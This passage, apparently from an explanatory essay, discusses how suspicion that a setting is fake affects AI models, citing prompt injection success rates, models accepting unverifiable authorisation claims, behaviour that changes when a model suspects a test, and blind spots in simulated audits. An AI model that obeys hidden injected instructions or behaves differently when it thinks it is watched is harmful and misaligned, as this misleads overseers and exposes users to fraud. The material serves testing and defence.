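Models would be less useful for security exercises if the rule made them refuse to attack an imitation company because it might be real. Operators can avoid this by listing the machines the model may attack, which none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents did. With a list, the model could leave other machines alone without working out whether they were real.

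A model that followed this rule would also be easier to test. If it treated possible harm as real in every setting, suspecting a test would no longer change its behaviour, so developers could learn more from simulations.

### Suspicion and gullibility

Making models less suspicious could make them easier to deceive. Criminals forge invoices, and attackers hide instructions in web pages for models to obey, a technique called *prompt injection*. A model trained to think fakery less likely in every case would catch fewer frauds.

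In Anthropic's tests, though, calling things fake and falling for tricks didn't consistently go together. Mythos 5.1 showed less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5, and its public version, Fable 5.1, was harder to trick than Fable 5. When the models operated a computer, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.5% against Fable 5.

In a web browser without extra safeguards, the rates were 2.64% and 6.04%. But Sonnet 5 did best in the browser test, at 0.28%, despite showing more motivated reasoning than Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify about as readily as Mythos 5 did, and more readily than Opus 5. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reducing suspicion has no drawbacks, but it does suggest that developers need to measure these weaknesses separately.

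A model can also refuse to rely on something without calling it fake. Suppose an email that seems to come from a company's finance director asks an AI assistant to pay a new supplier. The assistant can hold the payment until the director confirms it through a known phone number. That is the right response to an unverified request even if the email is genuine, so the assistant doesn't need to decide whether it is forged.

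To see whether training has improved a model's judgement, a developer has to count both the genuine items that the model calls fake and the fakes that it accepts. The discernment gap, which is the difference between the model's average ratings of true and false claims, can stay the same even when one of these errors gets worse. If training makes a model more suspicious, so that its ratings fall from 5 to 4 for true claims and from 3 to 2 for false ones, the gap is still 2, but the model now doubts true claims more. For this reason, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* also reports the average belief in true and false claims separately.

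It also reports the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and lowering every rating by the same amount does not change the result. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.68 without a briefing to between 0.81 and 0.82 with either briefing on tactics, so the model had become better at rating true claims above false ones.

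In another of the study's experiments, the researchers used their knowledge of tactics to generate more persuasive false claims, then briefed the models that judged them. The full briefing lowered average belief in 2,000 false claims by 0.60 points, more than offsetting the extra persuasiveness. But the test contained no true claims, so it counted only one of the two errors, and a model that had come to distrust everything would also have done well.

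Simulated tests of conduct can't be used to count false alarms, because they include no real settings for a model to mistake for fake ones. Anthropic's standard audit, for example, puts each model through about 4,100 sessions, all simulated. The company lists limited realism, very long tasks and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots. Developers can count false alarms in ordinary working traffic, where a model's conclusion that it is in a simulation is nearly always wrong, and in recorded output from real systems. They could also add a known number of forgeries to the recordings to measure how many the same model misses.
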